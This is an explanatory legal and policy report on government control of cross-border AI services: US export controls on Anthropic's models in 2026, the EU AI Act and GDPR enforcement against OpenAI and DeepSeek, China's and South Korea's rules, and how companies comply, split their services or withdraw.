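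The distillation argument also supports a different order from Lutnick's. Distilling a model takes a very large number of queries, so the natural remedy is to limit query volume and refuse known rivals. Neither measure would affect a lawyer in Lyon who asks Fable 5 to check a contract. Lutnick also gave a different reason for the order, the risk of diversion to military intelligence. US courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so it would be awkward for the government to cite distillation later.

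Another possible argument is that a password or API credential, which looks a little like a software key, should be treated as one. Under a rule that BIS added in December 2024, a software key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program itself. But BIS had long distinguished between giving a foreigner a licence key and letting the foreigner use software on an American server. Nearly every online service has a login, so if every login counted as a key, that distinction would disappear.

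Together, these arguments give Commerce a strong claim to the weights, a respectable claim to some answers, and a weak claim to the session as a whole, which is the claim it needed in June.

### Listing the weights

Commerce once had a more conventional way to control AI models. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set wide new limits on chip exports and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, under a new control list entry, 4E091.

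BIS warned American cloud companies to be careful when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then handed over the weights, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It also claimed jurisdiction over some weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer trained a sufficiently advanced model abroad on certain American chips, the weights were subject to the EAR, and so were versions that someone later fine-tuned. The rule could therefore have covered a model that a foreign company had trained in its own country.

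The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control on weights was still in the published regulations in April 2026, though many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations contained a control on model weights that the government had said it would not enforce. Reviving it would have been embarrassing, since the same administration had said the rule "stifled American innovation". It also would not have served the purpose, because it covered weights and not sessions.

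Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category for items the agency wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. Every developer could then check its own model against the thresholds, which is impossible with a private letter to one company. A temporary listing still wouldn't make using a model from abroad an export.

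### Sanctions and informational materials

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is in some ways better placed than BIS to control a service. It works mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block many kinds of dealings with foreigners, not only exports. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so OFAC wouldn't have to show that anyone there had received an item.

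But OFAC, which administers sanctions, has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, according to Harvard Law Review. The existing emergency order on information technology might have supplied a legal basis, but it targets imports from foreign adversaries, while Anthropic was selling an American product to customers mostly in friendly countries.

To protect the free exchange of information, Congress also limited IEEPA with the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the Act to block trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. OFAC applies this exemption only to materials that already exist, such as a finished novel. Someone could invoke it for a model's answers because they are text, but an answer composed on request for one customer is hard to fit within the exemption.

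The EAR generally lack this exemption, as Harvard Law Review says, but the Secretary may not use section 4817, which Lutnick cited, to control any technology that falls under IEEPA's exemptions. So the exemption could have mattered even though Treasury had nothing to do with the order. But winning on this point would have removed only one of Lutnick's two grounds, because section 744.22 doesn't contain the exemption.

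### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued the US government. The company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and had built it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), they could no longer do their jobs once Anthropic switched the models off.

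Legion sued the government, not Anthropic, on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Lutnick's order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also raised the informational-materials exemption. It wanted the court to cancel the order and planned to ask for a temporary block because it considered the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

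Legion's case would have tested the question without involving the difficult rules on deemed exports, because its developers were outside the United States. The court would have had to decide whether Anthropic transmits an item abroad when a programmer in Canada uses Fable 5. The government could easily have replied that the programmers were receiving source code, but Lutnick had written his order about the models.

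Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, who represented Legion, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That is one side's account, but the court never ruled on the question. The title of her firm's article on the withdrawal, Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), aptly suggests that the dispute could resume.

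### Rules and guidance since June

Lutnick did not concede any legal point when he lifted the controls. In his letter of 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports, which implies that Anthropic had needed one before (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Members of Congress continued to ask about the restrictions. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, asked which legal authorities the administration intended to use for future restrictions. In particular, it asked whether the administration would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how that would fit with existing law and the June executive order.

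The next rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad that they could not buy.

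BIS attached the licence to the chip, a physical product that plainly crosses a border, rather than declaring that renting computing power to a foreigner is an export. Such a declaration would have undone its 2009 opinion and helped the case for controlling sessions. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. BIS may have avoided the declaration because it doubted that such rentals are exports, or because controlling the chips was enough for its purpose.

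In the same rule, BIS finally deleted the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for AI models. If officials decide that another model is too dangerous for foreigners to use, they will have to write a new rule or send another private letter.

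## How do the European Union, China and other states reach AI services run from abroad?

Most governments that want to restrict a frontier model have no power over the company that built it. The United States could take Fable 5 offline with a letter because Anthropic is an American company. The European Union and South Korea instead apply their rules to foreign services that people on their territory use or are affected by. Those rules are hard to enforce against a company that has no staff or money there. China has power over some of the leading developers because they are Chinese, and it also keeps out foreign services that it hasn't approved.

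### When the AI Act applies to a foreign company

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, the Act applies in three situations that matter for services run from abroad.

- A company, wherever it is, places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means making it available there for the first time, free or for payment.
- An organisation in the EU uses an AI system in its work. The Act calls it a deployer.
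- A company outside the EU provides or deploys an AI system, and someone uses the system's output in the EU.

The EU AI Act's rule on output may cover a credit score computed in Lagos for a European lender. Article 2 covers output that "is used in the Union", but a recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, refers to output "intended to be used" there. If a consultant in Toronto writes a report with AI and a client forwards it to Lyon without telling the consultant, a literal reading of Article 2 covers the consultant, but the recital's wording does not. The recital's version is more sensible, since nobody can track where every answer ends up, but recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its text.

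The rule on output also applies only to AI systems, meaning finished products, not to the models inside them. If a developer licenses its model only to an American app maker and the app's answers are used in Madrid, the app maker may fall under the Act while the developer does not.

Article 2 exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and models built solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

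### Duties and dates for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it.

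Nobody could enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission acts through its AI Office, which can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Compliance Hub, a less authoritative source, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

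In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to simplify it. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, to 2027 and 2028, but did not delay enforcement against model developers. They made the AI Office the only supervisor of most products in which one company built both the model and the system around it (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. They also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

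If a foreign developer won't pay a fine, the Commission can more easily put pressure on its customers and resellers, because the Act also binds deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. A European cloud company would find it hard to keep selling a model that the Commission has ordered off the market, even if the developer ignores the order. The big American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have so far chosen to cooperate, and all four signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act.

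### Arranging a service to fall outside the Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. Fines for the worst breaches run to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Companies therefore have good reason to follow the Act's wording while avoiding its purpose, and the paper lists ways of doing this.

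- A person outside the EU reads the model's output and makes the decision that reaches the European customer. The company then argues that Europeans received a human decision and not an AI output.
- Ordinary software does the same job. Several AI models abroad label the speech, pictures and sound in a video, a rule-based program merges the labels into one, and only the merged label goes to users in the EU.
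- The company moves its servers or its training abroad.
- The company presents commercial work as scientific research, or releases a model as open source while withholding what others would need to use it.
- The company markets a product for schools as a general-purpose model, which has lighter duties than a high-risk system for education.

These are mostly predictions. The paper found little evidence that companies had done any of this in response to the Act by 2025, and most of its examples, such as carmakers redesigning vehicles to fit a lighter category, come from other fields.

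The human go-between is the most plausible of these defences for a business like the Lagos lender's supplier. But an officer who approves whatever the score recommends adds very little, and the rule on foreign output is meant to prevent circumvention, according to its recital. Moving the servers is a poor defence because Article 2 depends on where companies are and where people use the output. Google made a similar argument against a claim under Illinois's biometric data law, but the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in the state. Moving the training abroad is more promising because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training in another country.

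None of these arrangements helps a developer that sells a frontier model directly to Europeans, because that developer has placed the model on the EU market.

### Data protection and the ban on ChatGPT

The EU could act against foreign chatbots before it had an AI Act. Under Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company with no EU office must comply if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. It must also appoint a representative in the Union. National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover and forbid a company to process people's data. Because a chatbot has to process whatever the user types, such a ban in effect closes the service.

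Italy's authority, the Garante, gave OpenAI such an order on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, temporarily banning it from processing the data of people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory recorded that OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out a list of measures by the end of the month, and the service returned within weeks. OpenAI had only just set up an Irish subsidiary, so it complied mainly because it wanted to keep its Italian users.

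### The fine on OpenAI

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, citing, among other things, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The Garante has "temporarily" taken the decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), off its website and replaced it with a notice confirming the annulment.

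In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court found that the Garante was no longer the right authority, and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. A company with no establishment in the EU can face every national authority at once. If the company has an EU establishment, a lead authority in the country of its main base handles cross-border cases under the "one-stop shop". The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine.

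The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, and it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court relied instead on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its first EU base before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the court answered that this wording did not exclude breaches that had ended.

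Lawyers disagree about what happens to breaches from before OpenAI had a base in Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take over the case. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was based there, in which case nobody can. The 2019 opinion supports the law firm's view, since it provides for the lead authority to continue a transferred case. But the opinion is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

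If the critics are right, a foreign company could launch without an EU office, break the rules, and open an office before any authority finishes its case. Authorities can still take urgent temporary measures, so Italy could probably still order a quick ban, but any later fine would be uncertain.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek was a harder case for the Garante. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and whether the data went to China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. But the website still worked for registered users in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) therefore ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It listed breaches including an English-only privacy policy and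 the lack of an EU representative.

Breaking the order is a crime in Italy, but that is a weak threat to DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. The order was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). DeepSeek had taken some steps to comply with European law. It added a section for Europeans to its privacy policy in February 2025 and appointed an EU representative in late May.

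Berlin's data protection authority tried to act against DeepSeek through companies that, unlike DeepSeek, have something to lose in Germany. After DeepSeek ignored its request to withdraw the app or fix its data practices, the authority notified Apple and Google in June 2025 that the app was illegal content. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept DeepSeek in their German app stores.

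South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy's did. It found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative and translated its privacy policy into Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. The regulators' methods may also have mattered, since Korea's negotiated a way back into the market while Italy's banned the service two days after its first letter. But OpenAI also faced a sudden Italian ban and cooperated at once, which suggests that a company's interest in the market matters more than the regulator's method.

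Some operators may ignore regulators altogether. The Garante (2026) reports that it issued a temporary order against a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people. The AI Act now explicitly bans this kind of product, which clarifies the law but doesn't make the operator easier to reach.

### China's approvals at home

China has less need of a foreign company's cooperation because it can block a service on its own networks. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies that use a model only internally or serve only customers abroad. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of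 China can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

American developers such as Anthropic exclude China from their own supported-country lists, so a Chinese user often faces a block from both sides.

### China's limits on what leaves

China's Ministry of Commerce led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 that covered more than foreign access, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). Officials discussed limits on both closed and more open models, making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and controlling who may fund AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

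In May, an official court journal published a summary in which a group of Chinese legal experts described a possible tiered system. Basic open-source tools would need only a registration, and more advanced ones would need a security review. The system would bar developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or let them offer those models only within China. This is only a proposal, but it is more specific than anything officials have said.

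The clearest sign of a decision since then is the October plan that CNews described, which would restrict exports of the technology but not foreign use. That would be a sensible retreat for Beijing, because Chinese developers earn money from foreign users and a ban on foreign use would send them to American competitors.

Beijing has been firmer with companies than with users. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. It also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control law.

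### China's answer to other states' rules

China has also prepared for foreign rules that reach into its territory. State Council Decree No. 835, signed by the premier and dated 7 April 2026, targets foreign measures that violate international law and harm the interests of China, its citizens or its organisations. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) announced the decree on 13 April.

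Once officials identify such a measure, they can forbid companies to comply with it, put companies on a "malicious entity" list and take other countermeasures, while Chinese victims can sue for damages. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that the decree also affirms, for the first time, that China has extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to Regfollower, this jurisdiction covers activities with an "appropriate connection" to the country, a vague phrase that gives officials wide discretion. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has since issued its first blocking order against US sanctions.

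The decree can only deter companies with something to lose in China. Being put on the malicious entity list would do little harm to an American developer with no Chinese customers, staff or suppliers, but much more to a global cloud company or a German carmaker.

### South Korea's local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers AI abroad that affects users or markets in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Providers must label generated content and tell people when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations may also have to assess and reduce the risks.

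According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue, 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in AI revenue, or a million daily users in South Korea. OpenAI and Google both meet at least one of these thresholds. A company must also appoint a representative if the Ministry of Science and ICT has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a fault.

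IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the thresholds exempt all but the largest foreign firms. This seems overstated, since a firm only has to meet one threshold, and one of them is a modest $6.6 million in AI revenue. Its criticism of weak enforcement is more convincing. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,400), which is negligible for OpenAI, and the ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year.

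A representative at least gives the ministry someone to contact, whereas the privacy regulator had to reach DeepSeek by email in 2025. But the regulator succeeded with DeepSeek under the older privacy law, which is still the stronger tool.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Target | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer makes the model available in the EU | The developer, wherever it is | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
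| EU AI Act, AI systems run abroad | Someone uses the output in the EU | The system's provider and deployer | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for the worst breaches |
| GDPR | A company offers a service to people in the EU or monitors them | The company that decides how to use the data | Ban on processing; up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover |
| China's 2023 measures | A service for the public in mainland China | The service provider | Blocking of foreign services; penalties for domestic ones |
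| China's planned export limits | Advanced AI technology leaves China | Chinese developers | Not settled; officials discussed national security offences |
| China's Decree No. 835 | A foreign measure that China considers improper | Companies that carry it out | Orders not to comply, a blacklist, claims for damages |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI abroad affects Korean users or markets | AI businesses, with a representative for larger foreign ones | Orders to correct or suspend; fines up to 30 million won |

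Companies can obey most of these rules at once. For example, a developer can label its output for South Korea and publish a summary of its training content for the EU. The rules conflict when one state requires something that another forbids.

### Two demands on one Chinese model

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou sells access to an advanced model to manufacturers in Germany and Italy through a European cloud company. The developer keeps the weights secret. It has a representative in Dublin but no office or bank account in the EU, and its worldwide turnover is €300 million.

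The developer has placed its model on the EU market, so the AI Act applies. After reports that the model helps criminals write malware, the AI Office asks to evaluate it and demands the source code. China has adopted the export restrictions in the October plan and refuses to license the transfer.

If the developer refuses the Commission's demands, it could be fined up to €15 million, since that limit is higher than 3 per cent of its turnover (€9 million). The Commission would struggle to collect the money, but it could order the model off the market, and the cloud company would have to stop selling it. If the developer defies the Chinese government, its managers could face prosecution in the country where they live. So it will almost certainly refuse the Commission and lose its European customers.

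Beijing could strengthen the refusal by forbidding the developer to comply under Decree No. 835. The legal case for that would be weak, since the EU would only be regulating sales in its own market. But Chinese officials, not a neutral court, would decide whether the EU's demand was improper.

The two sides could still avoid the conflict. The AI Office could test the model through its API, so that no restricted technology left China. This would probably be enough to show whether the model writes malware, but it would reveal little about how it was trained. Beijing could also license a confidential disclosure to the AI Office alone, or let the Office's inspectors come to Hangzhou. A separate European version of the model would not help, because its source code would be subject to the same export restrictions.

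## Why do companies apply one country's rule to everyone, split the service or withdraw?

A company that faces a new rule in one country can apply the rule to its customers everywhere, run a different service in that country, stop serving the country, or switch the service off for everyone. The GDPR led companies to do each of the first three around the time it took effect on 25 May 2018. Google and Facebook changed their privacy terms for users worldwide, USA Today gave Europeans a cut-down website, and the Los Angeles Times blocked them. Switching a service off for everyone is rarer, but Anthropic did it with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

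Companies decide mostly on cost. Complying with a country's rule everywhere costs money, but so does telling customers apart by country, and a company that sorts them wrongly may have to pay a penalty.

### The Brussels Effect

Companies sometimes follow one country's strict rule everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) uses this to explain how EU standards spread abroad without other states' cooperation, and gives five conditions for it to happen.

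- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The state has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish breaches.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, for example, while capital can leave.
- Production is non-divisible, meaning that it costs more to make separate versions for different markets than to meet the strict rule everywhere.

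A company obeys the rule in Europe because the market is large, regulators enforce the rule and customers can't easily move elsewhere. It would give a customer in Ohio the same protection, which no law there requires, only because of non-divisibility. This means that offering different versions in different places is impractical or too expensive.

The usual example is California's car emission limits, which have often been tighter than those in the rest of the United States. Many writers assume that carmakers responded by building every car to meet them. One design can satisfy both sets of rules because a car that meets California's limits also meets looser ones. Frankenreiter calls such rules "nested" in *Cost-Based California Effects*. If two countries' rules are not nested but don't contradict each other, a worldwide standard has to combine them. If one country demands what another forbids,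 no worldwide standard is possible. A Chinese developer would face this problem if the EU demanded its source code and China refused to let the developer hand it over.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU AI Act while it was still a draft. In their account, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the European version elsewhere too. The second decision depends heavily on how early in development the two versions would have to diverge, because an early split means paying for most of the work twice.

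A late split can be very cheap. After the EU revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla limited Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is just as easy to confine to one region. But a rule about training data might force a developer to collect new data and train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost around $4.6 million to train. A frontier model now costs many times more.

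A company has less reason to apply one country's rule worldwide if the cost of complying grows with its number of users. Facebook had somewhere between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, and the number of moderators a company needs grows almost in proportion to its users. The AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems may create similar costs. A company that has already designed the oversight for Europe would still have to hire more overseers to extend it to Brazil.

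Siegmann and Anderljung expected worldwide compliance for some medical devices, worker management systems and legal software. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers already tailor products to each country. They also thought China would struggle to export its standards in the same way, because foreign companies often make separate products for the Chinese market.

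The duties that the final Act places on general-purpose models mostly fit the theory. A developer with one frontier model documents it and assesses its risks once, and a customer in Ohio uses the same model that the developer assessed for Europe. Rules about a model's answers are easier to confine to Europe because a developer can filter European traffic alone, but it may prefer not to. An AI company that turned off a safety filter outside Europe could be criticized, as the Swiss food company Nestlé was for more hazardous production in some developing countries.

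Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of distinguishing European customers from others to be low, since regulators would probably accept a good-faith check of network addresses or app stores. They added that the cost would rise if a state punished mistakes severely.

### Rules that bar people

Bradford's theory fits rules about products. If the EU restricts a chemical, a manufacturer can remove it from every bottle it sells. But when a rule bars certain people from a service, no version of the service is lawful for them. A company could treat everyone the same only by serving nobody, so it has to separate the barred customers from the rest or close the service.

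Suppose that a model has 100 million users and a state bars 60 million of them. The company has a filter that catches 99 per cent of the barred users and correctly admits 98 per cent of the other 40 million. That leaves 0.6 million violations and 39.2 million lawful users. Let *e* be what the company earns from each lawful user, and let *p* be the expected penalty for each violation, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Staying open pays if

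39.2 million × *e* > 0.6 million × *p*,

which means that *p* must be less than about 65 times *e*.

| Filter | Violations | Lawful users served | Staying open pays if the expected penalty per violation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of barred users, admits 98% of others | 0.6 million | 39.2 million | about 65 times the earnings per lawful user |
| Catches 90% of barred users, admits 98% of others | 6 million | 39.2 million | about 6.5 times |
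| None | 60 million | 40 million | about 0.67 times |

If the company earns $20 from each lawful user and the state punishes one violation in a hundred, staying open is profitable with the 99 per cent filter as long as the fine is under about $130,000. The limit falls to about $13,000 with the 90 per cent filter, which lets through ten times as many barred users, and to about $1,300 with no filter.

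The example leaves out the cost of the filter and any money the company makes from barred users who get through, which would raise each multiple by one. It also treats every penalty as money. A manager who might go to prison won't do this calculation, and a company may not know the penalty in advance. In June 2026, Anthropic faced threats of both civil and criminal penalties and had no working way to check nationality, so the bottom row is closest to its position that night.

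The same arithmetic explains over-compliance, which means refusing more customers than a rule requires. Suppose the company can buy a stricter filter that catches 99.5 per cent of barred users but admits only 80 per cent of lawful ones. It halves the violations, to 0.3 million, but turns away 8 million lawful customers instead of 0.8 million. If the expected penalty per violation is 50 times the earnings per lawful user, the company still makes nearly twice as much with the stricter filter (17 million × *e*, against 9.2 million × *e*). The stricter filter is more profitable whenever the expected penalty is over 24 times the earnings per lawful user.

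When a company in this position refuses a lawful customer, it loses only that customer's money, but it can lose far more by admitting a barred one. It will therefore refuse customers whose status is unclear unless someone makes refusal expensive too.

### What companies did after the GDPR

For a company outside the EU, whether the GDPR applies depends on the user's location, not citizenship, so such companies should have found it easy to limit compliance to Europe. If Bradford's theory is right even here, European rules should have changed websites that had no European users.

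Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* by following 110,706 websites from twelve months before the law took effect to six months after. When a page loads, it often contacts other companies' servers, for example to show advertisements or count visitors, and those companies may collect personal data. The researchers counted the outside servers each site used and, separately, those that placed cookies, small files that identify a returning visitor. They grouped the websites by the owner's location and whether the site had a European audience, and compared each group just before and just after the law took effect.

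| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside servers | Change in outside servers that place cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows a small Brussels Effect, which faded quickly. By November 2018, sites beyond the GDPR's reach were using more outside servers than before the law took effect. The researchers had no clean comparison group, since the law took effect everywhere on the same day, and they avoid strong claims about cause. They checked whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, two months earlier, could explain the drop, and found that requests to Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. Some of the sites in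 the bottom row probably had a few European visitors whom the data missed, and their owners may simply have been nervous about the law.

Studies of privacy policies appear to conflict. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found that 75 per cent of the firms they sampled used the same policy on their American and European websites, and they attribute this to the cost of running two standards in one firm. Frankenreiter tracked the policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019 and found that only a small minority of American services had adopted GDPR-compliant policies for everyone. Most companies that updated their policies for the GDPR reserved at least some of the new rights for Europeans.

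Both findings can be true because one document can contain a section that applies only to Europeans. A count of shared documents would then overstate how far European rights had spread. Frankenreiter's evidence is more useful here because it concerns the rights themselves. It suggests that online services can usually treat people differently by country without much expense.

Few companies adopted the European standard for everyone, and Frankenreiter also doubts that cost was their main reason. They may have wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. The reason matters to the customer in Ohio because a company that extends a protection for publicity can drop it when the publicity stops, whereas one that does so because two systems cost too much will probably keep it.

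Many American newspapers chose to withdraw from the EU rather than comply with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *These Major U.S. News Sites Are Blocked in the EU* (Reints, 2018) reports that roughly a third of the top 100 were blocking Europeans when the law took effect. Two months later, one archivist still counted more than 1,000 unavailable sites of all kinds. Lee Enterprises, which publishes local papers, called its European traffic "de minimis" and said it had no plans to comply. The blocks affected anyone in Europe, including American tourists.

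Blocking European readers was probably sensible for a paper in Iowa, which earned very little from readers in Belgium. But size doesn't explain much of the pattern. *Forbidden fruit or soured grapes?* (Thurman, Sly and colleagues, 2022) reports that every newspaper site owned by Tribune Publishing, New Media Investment Group or Lee blocked Europeans, while none of McClatchy's did. Head offices evidently judged the same legal risk differently. A trade association said that publishers couldn't tell which systems for recording consent would satisfy regulators. The publisher of the entertainment site Topix said that Europe wasn't a big enough market to justify unknown risks.

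By withdrawing, the larger papers lost more readers than they may have expected. Thurman and colleagues studied British visitors to sites that reopened after blocking them for between six and 28 months. They compared these visitors with Canadians, who never lost access, and the sites with American ones that never blocked anyone. After the sites reopened, monthly visitor numbers were 44 to 61 per cent lower than before the block, and a general decline in the market explained only part of the loss. USA Today, which had offered Europeans reduced content instead of blocking them, also lost visitors, but those who remained came more often and read more.

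Some publishers that withdrew from Europe did not return. Two and a half years after the GDPR took effect, the GDELT Project's *The Strange Case of a Rise in HTTP 451 Errors* found American sites still blocking European visitors, including the student newspaper at Pennsylvania State University. Keeping the block cost nothing, but removing it would have meant paying a lawyer first.

### Software under sanctions

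Sanctions give companies a stronger reason to be careful, because the penalties are severe and violators may lose access to the American market. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 to comply with US sanctions. Public projects stayed open, but users lost private and paid features. Under GitHub's current rules, users in places still under sanctions can't download or delete the code in their restricted private projects, because GitHub believes it legally needs government permission to offer this.

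GitHub then spent about two years persuading OFAC, the US sanctions office, to grant it a licence for Iran. *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced the licence, which covers all of GitHub's hosting services, free and paid. MSPoweruser reported that Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the company had shown how its service supported free speech and the free flow of information.

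GitHub needed a licence to lift its restrictions, so it would be unfair to call them plain over-compliance. Other companies had less of an excuse, because a US general licence called D-1 already allowed any company to sell personal communications tools and services to Iranians without applying. In *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), the Center for Human Rights in Iran urged companies to use the licence, and to ask the government to clarify it and set up payment channels. When the US widened the licence during the 2022 protests in Iran, GitHub welcomed the change, saying it would make it easier for other platforms to serve Iranians.

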